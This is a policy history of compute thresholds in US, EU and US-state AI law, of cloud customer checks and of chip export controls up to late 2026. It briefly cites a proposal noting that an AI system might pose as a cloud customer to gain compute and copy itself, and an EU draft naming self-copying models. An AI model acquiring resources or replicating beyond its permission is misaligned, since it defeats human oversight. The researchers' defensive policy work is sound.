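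He was much less happy with the threshold of 10^23 for biological models. At least one model had apparently passed it already, and a developer could escape it by mixing in enough other data that the training was no longer "primarily" biological. He thought screening synthetic DNA orders would do more good. Anderljung and colleagues had also left narrow biological models to other rules. The drafters did not simply copy what the advocates of compute thresholds wanted, and this threshold probably came from someone else, perhaps a specialist in biological weapons.

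Other researchers defended the general approach more cautiously. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", but a useful one because it is fairly easy to measure.

The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, along with many of Biden's other orders. The Commerce Department had not yet finalized its permanent reporting rules. Very few models had passed 10^26 by then, so the reporting requirement had mostly applied to models that companies were still planning or training.

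## How compute thresholds entered European and US state law

By January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order, the European Union had written a compute threshold into law, and California's legislature had passed a bill containing one. These measures are in one way a better test of the researchers' influence than the chip controls, because fear of China's armed forces explains a great deal about the chip controls but almost nothing about a rule that makes a French or Californian developer test its own model. But many legislators wanted to regulate AI after ChatGPT came out, regardless of what the researchers proposed, and a legislature that needed a threshold could copy one from another government.

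### The EU act before compute

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft mostly regulated AI according to how it was used, with the strictest rules for a list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then each adopted a position and negotiated a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues.

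The Council settled its position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Parliament voted six months later, so it had time to react. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an academic commentary, Parliament wanted the developers of all foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with help from independent experts. Compute thresholds entered the debate only later, during the trilogues.

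The European Parliament decided to regulate foundation models themselves before anyone in the negotiations proposed sorting them by compute. Without the researchers who promoted compute thresholds, the EU would probably still have regulated these models, and might have put the heavier duties on more of them.

Several groups were lobbying for stricter rules by then. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, sent the negotiators recommendations on general-purpose AI in July. In September, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed dividing general-purpose models into tiers, with more duties for the riskier ones. But EU officials could also have taken this idea from the EU's own Digital Services Act, which already gave every online platform some duties and the very large ones more.

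### October 2023: a threshold without a number

In the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (17 October 2023), Spain, which then chaired the Council, suggested extra duties for "very capable" foundation models, meaning those that went beyond the state of the art. Their developers would have to assess risks and let outside testers look for weaknesses before release.

The presidency needed a way to identify these models and admitted that nobody yet had good tools for predicting or measuring their capabilities. It wrote that "researchers have identified proxies such as the amount of compute" and proposed a threshold in FLOP. It gave no figure but said the threshold could match the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025.

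A model that passed the threshold would only be presumed to be very capable. Its developer would have to notify a new AI Office, and could then argue that the model was not. The Office could also put a model below the threshold in the same category, for instance after a warning from scientists. Advocates of compute thresholds had recommended using them in much like this way, as a first filter that officials could correct.

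Biden signed his order 13 days after the date of the note, so the presidency can't have got the idea of a compute threshold from the signed order. The presidency also said that the idea came from researchers, which BIS never did in the preambles to its chip rules.

It did not name the researchers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the suggestion to the "Center for AI Governance", presumably GovAI. This is weak evidence, because the work cited for it is a study of how training compute has grown, not a proposal to regulate by compute. The commentary also points to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had been public for three months. That paper is a more plausible source, though not all of its authors came from the safety community.

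### Who opposed it

Google objected that month to nearly every part of the plan. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), it asked legislators to imagine two models trained with the same compute. One developer checks its data for errors and bias and keeps testing the model for safety, while the other does much less. The two models would be on the same side of any compute threshold, although one is plainly safer. Google also pointed to small models such as Mistral 7B, which performed surprisingly well for their size. It preferred to judge models by their performance in tests, as regulators judge cars by crash tests.

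The example is a good argument against treating compute as a measure of risk, but a weaker one against using compute to decide which models to examine, since a regulator would discover the difference between the two through an examination. Google conceded that the tests it preferred were "very nascent" and wanted voluntary codes to define them. It also had a commercial reason to prefer voluntary codes, because it was about to release its Gemini models.

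The more serious opposition came from governments. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for a meeting on 9 November, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. The next day the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models (Bareis 2023). They wanted codes of conduct instead. Germany and France feared that regulation would disadvantage their own AI companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*. After the final negotiations in December, Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

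Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, proposed a different kind of law on 1 December. Under it, any commercial developer would register its models in a public database and publish information about them. Legislators could therefore have chosen a policy that covered more companies and demanded less from each.

### Why the European figure is a tenth of the American one

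In a second *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November, the presidency of the Council of the European Union first proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same as in Biden's order four weeks earlier. It also proposed a test based on reach, which a model would meet if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Eight days later, a leaked draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lowered the figure to 10^25 and dropped the business-user test from the article on classification. The draft is marked as a revision of a Commission proposal, so the Commission may well have suggested the lower figure. The drafters gave no reason for it.

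| Date | Text | Compute threshold | Other ways to be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | None | Duties for all foundation models |
| 17 October 2023 | Presidency note | Proposed, without a figure | Decision by the AI Office; a separate tier for systems with many users |
| 28 November 2023 | Presidency proposal | 10^26 | 10,000 business users; decision by the AI Office |
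| 6 December 2023 | Leaked draft | 10^25 | Tests of capability; decision by the AI Office |

The negotiators probably lowered the threshold because they had changed their minds about which models to cover. In October the presidency was aiming at models more capable than any then available. By late November it had defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. GPT-4 fitted that definition because it was one of the most advanced models, but its training compute was far below the 10^26 threshold in the November text. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, the nearest power of ten below GPT-4's training compute, meant that it covered GPT-4.

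Consistent with this, the European Commission later said the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and repeated the phrase about matching or exceeding the best so far. Dropping the business-user test gave the negotiators another reason to lower the threshold. Under the November proposal, which included that test, a popular model could have come under the rules however little compute its developer had used. Without it, a threshold of 10^26 would not have created a presumption about any model then on the market.

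The new definition may have come from Britain. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records that, for its AI Safety Summit at the start of November, the British government defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The presidency used nearly the same words four weeks later. If the presidency borrowed them, the EU took its first figure from the US and its definition from Britain, then had to change the figure because it did not fit the definition.

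The threshold may also have had a political motive. Setting it at the level of GPT-4 would put the heaviest duties on a few mostly American companies and spare the European ones that Germany and France wanted to protect. But no published text gives this as the reason, and a threshold of 10^26 would have spared the European companies for longer. Clark guessed in 2024 that Mistral, the leading French developer, had already passed 10^25 with its Mistral Large model.

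The EU also counts more of the computing that goes into a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The act counts all computing meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and producing artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 for the rest. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 passes the EU's threshold, although pre-training alone would not.

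Critics disagreed about whether the figure was too high or too low. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, called it too high the day after the negotiators reached their deal, because he thought only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others exceeded it. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He was probably right about the trend, since by April 2025 outside estimates put about thirty models above 10^25. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act. In December 2023 it told journalists that the figure was only a starting point, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*.

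The Commission has since also used compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its guidelines include models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The negotiators' draft had instead suggested a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The two tests can give different answers, because a billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

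### How much of the EU threshold to credit to researchers

Legislators who knew nothing about AI risk would probably have sorted models by their number of users. They were used to measuring size that way from the Digital Services Act, and the presidency's October note suggested thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users for AI systems. Counting users makes sense if the worry is disinformation or market power, but much less if the worry is that a model could help build a weapon, because one user might be enough. The negotiators started with both compute and user numbers but kept only compute as an automatic trigger, leaving user numbers as something the Commission may consider. This is fairly good evidence that ideas from AI risk research affected the form of the law.

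The leaked draft contains more direct evidence. In explaining systemic risk, the drafters mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. BIS never cited such dangers in its main chip rules. The drafters also list "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", which closely resembles the wording on cyberattacks in Biden's order.

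But they attributed these concerns to "international approaches", not to researchers. On 30 October, the G7 countries had agreed on a code of conduct that recommended special attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By December, a European official could have learned the researchers' vocabulary entirely from other governments.

The researchers probably made the EU act narrower. Parliament had wanted all foundation model developers to deal with foreseeable risks. In the final act, developers below the threshold mainly have to document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, unless the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk. Focusing on the largest models may also have made the law easier for reluctant governments to accept. If so, the threshold helped save the rules for the most capable models, and Parliament's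 wider version might have failed.

### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, about three months after Biden signed his order. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. AI risk groups openly campaigned for it, making it the clearest case in this history of such groups seeking a law for their own reasons.

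The bill's figure of 10^26 almost certainly came from the federal order. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the order and the bill both counted integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as FLOP. The EU act counts only FLOP, and so did Anderljung and colleagues when they gave 10^26 as an example. A drafter who took the figure directly from their paper would have had no particular reason to add integer operations.

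The drafters of SB 1047 also addressed a gap that the paper had identified, that someone might train an existing model further. If further training of a covered model used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill treated the result as a new covered model. Otherwise, the result remained a derivative of the original. The drafters therefore did more than copy the order's interim threshold, which had no such rule.

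The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected partly to the threshold, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. It replaces the test of a model's cost with a test of the company's revenue, and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million a year. A start-up that raised $200 million and spent most of it on one training run could have come under SB 1047, but would avoid SB 53's main duties until its annual revenue passed $500 million.

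The change also avoids a problem with falling chip prices. Clark's cost estimate for a run of 10^26 operations was just above SB 1047's cost threshold. On cheaper chips, the same run would have cost less than that threshold, and the bill would have stopped covering models that passed its compute threshold.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it contained a threshold, which he had objected to. The larger change was in companies' obligations. SB 1047 would have required them to take precautions against serious harm, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The advocates of SB 1047 thus had more influence over which models the law covers than over how strictly it regulates them.

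### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, the same as SB 1047. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois modelled SB 315 on both states' bills and added outside audits.

| Law | Which models or developers | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
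|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and attack | Adopted in June 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | Precautions against serious harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | In force |
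| New York RAISE Act | As passed in June 2025, above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs | Similar to California's; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on the California and New York bills | Similar, with outside audits | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Copying between governments

The dates and wording in this table suggest that most of these governments copied the 10^26 figure rather than independently deciding that the researchers were right about it. The Spanish presidency used the American figure four weeks after the order, California used it three months after the order, and the other two states followed California. Five texts with a common source are little better than one as evidence that the number has merit, or that researchers persuaded each legislature separately.

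Copying can still spread a researcher's influence. If Anderljung and colleagues or RAND supplied the figure for the order, they indirectly influenced every law that borrowed it, including laws whose drafters had never heard of them. That influence would extend to many laws, but only to a definition that legislators needed and did not want to invent. It would explain little about why they wanted a law.

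Legislators also didn't have to copy this part of the order. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, and a state could have taken those up and left regulation of the largest models to the federal government. In Congress, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a framework with a compute threshold that would have required some developers to get a licence before deploying a model, which went well beyond the reports the order required. Congress did not enact it. The order gave legislators a threshold they could use, but somebody still had to want duties for frontier developers and work to get them passed.

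The European Parliament wanted such duties before the threshold was added, so the researchers mainly influenced the law's form. In California, ChatGPT would have led to some AI bills without the researchers, but probably about harms that voters already knew, such as faked videos and biased decisions. A bill about catastrophes that no model had yet caused needed advocates who took those catastrophes seriously, and in early 2024 most such people belonged to the safety community or had learned the argument from it. Without them, SB 1047 would probably not have existed in that form, and SB 53, which Wiener wrote after SB 1047's defeat, would have been much less likely.

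## Customer checks and reporting by cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a large AI model. The two requirements have different origins. The identity checks began as a defence against hackers, in an order by President Trump that did not mention AI. The training reports came from President Biden's 2023 order, and AI risk researchers had been asking for similar reports.

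### Hackers on rented servers

Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. According to the order, foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them to steal data or attack infrastructure, and moving to other servers before investigators could get the records. Foreign resellers, which rent servers from an American provider and rent them out again, made the hackers even harder to trace.

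Trump's order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreigner who opened an account. Providers would have to record each customer's name, address, national identification number, payment details and login IP addresses. The order also allowed the commerce secretary to ban or restrict accounts for people or countries linked to hacking. Trump used emergency powers under the national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Trump's national security adviser described the order as closing a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" for American cloud services (O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*).

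Khan's CSET report, which proposed vetting large purchases of cloud computing, came out the same month but is very unlikely to have influenced the order. Khan wanted to know who was buying enough computing power to train advanced AI, whereas Trump wanted to check every foreign account, however small, because a hacker may need only one cheap server.

Commerce missed Trump's deadline. In September 2021 it asked the public how to carry out the order, and received 21 comments. Some commenters thought hackers could get past any identity check. Others warned that restrictions on accounts would drive foreign customers to cloud companies in other countries. Commerce then took more than two years to propose a rule.

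### What AI researchers wanted from cloud companies

Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), called cloud "another choke point" in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. Most leading AI developers either are cloud providers or work with one. A provider can cut off a dangerous customer at any time, but a government has far less control over a chip once it has left the country. Heim thought that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time, so checking them would be a much smaller job than checking every foreign customer.

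Cloud providers generally can't see what their customers are computing. Heim pointed out that this is why Netflix is willing to rent servers from Amazon, which has a competing video service. But providers know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it, and they can use those records to estimate training compute. If a customer rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and each averages 800 trillion operations a second, together they do 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations after about 145 days. That average is 40 percent of the chip's theoretical speed, the same share Jack Clark assumed in his cost estimates.

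GovAI (2023) had already asked for know-your-customer checks on customers using very large amounts of compute, in a submission to a British government review. Janet Egan and Heim proposed a US version in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published on 20 October 2023. They based it on banking, where companies must know who their clients are and look for signs of fraud. Cloud providers would check customers who used more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report those who matched a high-risk profile written by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

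Egan and Heim argued that the scheme would show the government when someone was close to a large advance in AI and help officials learn enough to regulate the technology. They also argued that cloud companies could enforce later safety rules, since a developer that rents its chips cannot start a large training run without its provider. In a note, they added that a customer might itself be an AI system trying to get more computing power, for instance to copy itself, so providers should check that every customer was a legitimate legal entity. Security officials worried about hackers probably would not have thought of that reason for an identity check.

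The paper came out ten days before Biden signed his order, almost certainly too late to have prompted the order's clause on cloud companies. Egan and Heim said that Microsoft and other AI researchers had already proposed such a scheme. Officials could have got the idea from any of these people, or from Khan, who had worked in the White House by then.

### How Biden's order joined the two

Biden's order used the same emergency powers as Trump's order and took its definitions of cloud services and foreign customers from Trump's. In section 4.2(c), the White House told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large AI model. The next subsection extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. Commerce combined these instructions with Trump's in its January 2024 proposed rule, *Taking Additional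 Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

| Provision | Trump's order, January 2021 | Biden's order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by US cloud providers | All foreign account holders | No change | Included |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | Mentions people who sublet, but sets no separate duty for resellers | Required | Included |
| Customer records | Name, address, national identification number, payment, contact details, internet addresses | Same list for resellers' customers, without the identification number | Same list, without the identification number |
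| Power to ban or restrict accounts | For people or countries linked to hacking | No change | Procedure for using it |
| Reports on AI training | None | When a foreign customer trains a large model | Within 15 days, with details of the training run |
| Compute threshold | None | 10^26 operations, on a sufficiently large cluster | Commerce to set it in a separate notice |

The reseller clause evidently contains text copied from Trump's order. Both orders' lists of records include "the date and time of each such access or administrative action", and most of the other items are also nearly identical. The clause on training reports has no counterpart in the earlier order.

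The new clause covered models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", although elsewhere in section 4.2 Biden also asked developers about biological weapons and self-replication. The inherited legal powers probably explain the narrower wording. The 2015 emergency was about cyberattacks, so using it to require reports on AI training meant presenting those reports as a defence against cyberattacks. The wording is therefore weak evidence that hacking was the drafters' only worry. It also made little difference at first, because the order treated every model above the interim threshold as potentially useful to hackers, whatever the model was for.

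The interim threshold was looser for cloud customers than for developers who had to report their own models. A cloud provider had to report a training run only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that could, in theory, do 10^20 operations a second. Clark put the H100's theoretical speed at 2,000 trillion operations a second, so a cluster would need 50,000 H100s to reach that speed. A foreign company could rent 10,000 H100s for five months and use more than 10^26 operations, and its provider would not have to report the run.

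Commerce kept the connection to hacking in the proposed rule but interpreted it broadly. The rule's definition covered models that could help with finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing passwords, choosing targets or spreading disinformation. Providers would have to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. They would also describe how the model's weights were protected and report any theft of weights or similar breach in the previous four years. The information about weights is relevant to concerns about who might obtain a powerful model, but it would not help investigators find a hacker who had rented a server.

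Providers usually can't see what their customers are doing, so Commerce required them to report what they knew or had reason to know, and they could not avoid this duty by deliberately ignoring evidence. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up partly by giving it cloud credits. The company would have to file a report if it had reason to believe that the start-up would use the credits to train a large enough model.

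Other details of the proposal also show that the two duties remained separate. Commerce offered to exempt providers with good security practices from the identity checks but not from the training reports. It dropped the national identification number because commenters in 2021 had persuaded it that checking these numbers would be too burdensome. Those comments were about Trump's order, so they did not address the training reports.

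Six weeks before the proposed rule, Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that they welcomed the measures in Biden's order, which "form the basis of a KYC scheme", but wanted more. They asked Commerce to state explicitly that the reports would cover dangerous models without special hacking abilities. They also wanted cloud companies to report regional totals of compute use to the government every six months, and to look out for customers who split a large training run between several providers. Commerce adopted none of these suggestions in its proposed section on training reports. The proposal was probably nearly finished when they wrote, so this is weak evidence of whether their earlier work had influenced it.

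Two months after the proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) used Biden's order as its main example of how the United States was beginning to require records from cloud companies. That description is fair for records about AI training, but Trump had ordered cloud companies to keep records about foreign customers nearly three years before Biden's order, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Renting a chip that China cannot buy

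People who wanted to keep AI chips from China had their own reason to care about the cloud. A Chinese company that could not buy an A100 under the 2022 controls could still rent one in a data centre abroad and train a model over the internet.

The proposed rule would have done little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips. The law firm Nixon Peabody's briefing *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) noted that the rule would be separate from the export control regulations. A Chinese company would have had to identify itself, and its provider would have had to report a very large training run, but the company could have kept renting chips unless Commerce acted against it for hacking. Commerce also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies from its definition of a US provider. The rule would have covered a foreign-owned data centre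 only if it resold an American company's service.

In the October paper and in their comment to BIS, Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting AI chips to Chinese companies. They thought a ban would make American cloud companies lose business, encourage China to make its own chips and send customers to countries with weaker rules. They also thought existing models had not yet shown security risks serious enough to justify strong restrictions. They preferred to refuse large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List and wait to see whether the next models were dangerous. If those models were dangerous, American providers could quickly cut off other Chinese customers. Like Khan in his 2021 plan for chip sales, they wanted to keep supplying most Chinese customers so that the United States could threaten to stop.

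Some legislators wanted to go further. A House bill introduced in July 2023 would have banned American support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim discussed the bill in their paper three months later, so the paper can't have inspired it. But Heim had also co-written an article called *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*. He was contributing to the debate about export controls as well as AI safety, and legislators may have learned about this gap in the controls partly from people like him.

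The later Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 export control law to cover foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 in April 2025, two days after its introduction (FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*). The full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*).

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). One of the Republicans was Tom Cotton, who had asked for countrywide controls on chip design software in 2021. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, the bill's main sponsors argued that the 2018 law did not explicitly cover remote access. Anyone who supported the chip controls could accept that argument, because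 a ban on buying chips loses much of its effect if the same companies can rent them. Such a large majority in the House is also hard to attribute to a small group of researchers, especially when two of the best-known advocates of customer checks had argued against a blanket ban.

### What became of each measure

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order on cloud customers, 2021 | Not cancelled by the revocation of Biden's AI order |
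| Biden's clauses on training reports and resellers, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce's proposed rule, 2024 | No final version on record in the sources cited here |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House; in a Senate committee at the last recorded update, in June 2026 |
| BIS rule on remote access, November 2026 | In force |

It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew the 2024 proposal or left it unfinished. These sources do not include a final version, though one may exist. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he removed the instruction on which Commerce had based the training reports, but the identity checks were still backed by Trump's own order. Biden had cited that order in the title of the White House's *An Executive Order Taking Additional Steps to Deal with the National Emergency* (2025), another measure on cyberattacks, four days before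 he left office. Commerce could therefore have finished the identity checks without the AI provisions.

In June 2026 both versions of the Remote Access Security Act were with the Senate Banking Committee, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* pages on Congress Docket and wtfvote.us. Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule in November 2026 that restricts rentals through the existing controls on hardware. It had earlier required H200 sellers to list remote users in China and certain other countries. These measures collect some of the information that customer checks would have provided, but they do so to control exports.

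### Credit for the identity checks

AI risk researchers did not cause the identity checks. Trump ordered them because of hackers, and checking every foreign customer suits that purpose much better than it suits Egan and Heim's. Concern about hackers can also explain the extension to resellers, since Trump had already complained in 2021 that resellers helped hackers to hide.

The researchers may still have affected the timing. Commerce had been working on the identity checks for three years without proposing a rule. Biden's AI order then gave it 90 days to propose the training reports, and it filed a proposal covering both two days before that deadline. The order seems to have sped up a stalled cybersecurity rule. Commerce might have been about to publish the checks anyway, but it had missed its earlier deadline by two and a half years, so it would be quite a coincidence if it was ready just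 in time for the new one. If researchers helped bring about the AI order, they probably also helped bring the identity checks forward, at least as a proposal.

### Credit for the training reports

The case for crediting the researchers is much stronger for the training reports. GovAI had proposed closely related measures before Biden's order, and Khan had suggested vetting large cloud purchases in 2021. The cloud clause also used the same 10^26 threshold as the order's reporting requirement for developers, which drew heavily on proposals from RAND and from Anderljung and colleagues. Nothing in Trump's order would have led Commerce to count the operations in a training run.

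Microsoft had supported customer checks too, so officials could have heard the idea from a company that sells cloud computing. They might also have wanted the reports in order to watch China, but Biden's clause fits a worry about powerful models better. It applied to customers from every foreign country, whereas an official concerned only with China would more naturally have asked for reports on Chinese customers, including those who rented many chips without training an enormous model. Without the researchers, Commerce would probably still have proposed identity checks at some point, but the rule would have been unlikely to include reports on AI training.

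## What survived when the officials left

A policy that depends on a few officials should weaken once they leave, so President Trump's return in January 2025 is a rough test of how much the chip controls and the rules on AI models depended on the people behind them. The controls on chipmaking equipment and the ban on selling Nvidia's newest chips to China survived. But the new administration gave up the Biden team's aim of keeping the largest possible lead, and allowed sales of older AI chips. It also dropped federal reporting on AI models, then restricted two models directly in 2026.

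### Who left

In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, whom he had appointed a few months earlier to Chhabra's old job on the National Security Council. According to The Wire China, the administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had been central to the chip controls under Biden, and replaced it with a supply chain security team. In July the State Department closed an office that helped coordinate chip and AI policy. BIS lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences. One former official compared the result to "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

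These departures left few people inside the government to defend the controls. But many of the specialists who left had no connection to CSET, so a control that weakened afterwards may have depended on people who understood chips, whether or not they came from CSET. The president's aims changed at the same time, and export controls came second to trade talks with China. A small group now made the decisions, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI.

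### What the new administration kept

The November 2026 rule on remote access left the technical thresholds for chips unchanged, according to *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But the rule removed the Biden administration's control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

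| Measure | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Equipment controls | Kept, and tightened for some foreign-owned factories in China |
| Chip performance thresholds | Kept |
| Ban on selling China Nvidia's newest chips | Kept |
| Sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Banned in 2025, then allowed that August for a share of the revenue |
| Sales of the H200 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
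| AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights | Not enforced from May 2025; rescinded in November 2026 |
| Reports on AI models under Biden's order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | New licence requirement in November 2026 |

A licence requirement can survive without anyone in government believing in it, because ignoring an application has the same effect as refusing it. In 2025 BIS almost stopped approving applications, and tens of thousands piled up. The Wire China points out that the backlog kept chips and machines from Chinese companies. So BIS may have become stricter for a while partly because it had lost its experts. Inertia also kept the Diffusion Rule, which the administration openly disliked, on the books for 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it.

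The equipment controls had active supporters too. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 proposed extending them to the components of chipmaking machines, and did not call for removing any existing control. In August BIS announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to supply their own factories in China, which the 2022 rule had treated leniently. We would expect this if the equipment controls had never depended on the former CSET staff.

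New people also defended the ban on the newest chips. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in July 2025 that the highest-end chips should stay out of China. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the AI plan, told The Wire China that the controls were really about economic competition, and called the military explanation "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thought China's army would get the computing it needed with or without the H20. A commercial motive like this could keep the ban in place even if nobody in the White House shared the 2022 group's beliefs about compute.

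### Trading the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and it was the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. The Trump administration at first went further than Biden's and banned it, along with a similar chip from AMD. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let both companies sell the chips in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It had not yet put the deal into a rule when BIS began approving licences, so Nvidia could ship some H20s without paying.

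The administration had just done something similar with chip design software. It restricted sales to China in May 2025 because Beijing had suspended exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. It lifted the restriction a few weeks later, in July, after China agreed to resume some of those exports. McCaul and Cotton had asked for such a control in 2021, describing it as a matter of military security.

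The H200 was a much larger concession. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20. Trump announced in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into its rules in January 2026 and required the chips to be tested in US laboratories, which also let the government charge a 25 percent tariff on them. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran calculated that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories would make that year.

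Most of those chips never reached China, largely because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first shipments to ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why.

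The H200 is two generations behind the chips that Nvidia was selling elsewhere by late 2026. Sullivan had rejected the policy of keeping China only a couple of generations behind in September 2022, when his staff expected compute to decide which country led in AI. Trump therefore reversed the part of the chip controls that had depended most on the specialists' beliefs. He did not restore the rules of 2021, when Nvidia could sell its best chip to any Chinese company not on a blacklist. Nvidia also asked to sell China its Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration never agreed.

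This pattern fits the view that the White House group mattered more for the chip ban than for the equipment controls. Some officials told The Wire China much the same thing, blaming the H20 deal on lost expertise rather than a deliberate change of strategy, though they have an obvious reason to think that experts matter. A simpler explanation for the decisions is that Trump wanted a trade deal and was willing to allow chip sales to get one. A president who shared McCaul's and Cotton's views might have kept the whole ban even with the same offices closed.

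### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia had lobbied against the controls since 2022 with little success. Under Trump, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could take his case directly to the president. When Trump defended the H20 deal in August 2025, he called the chip "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded like Nvidia's private talking points. Huang also lobbied for months before the H200 decision. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

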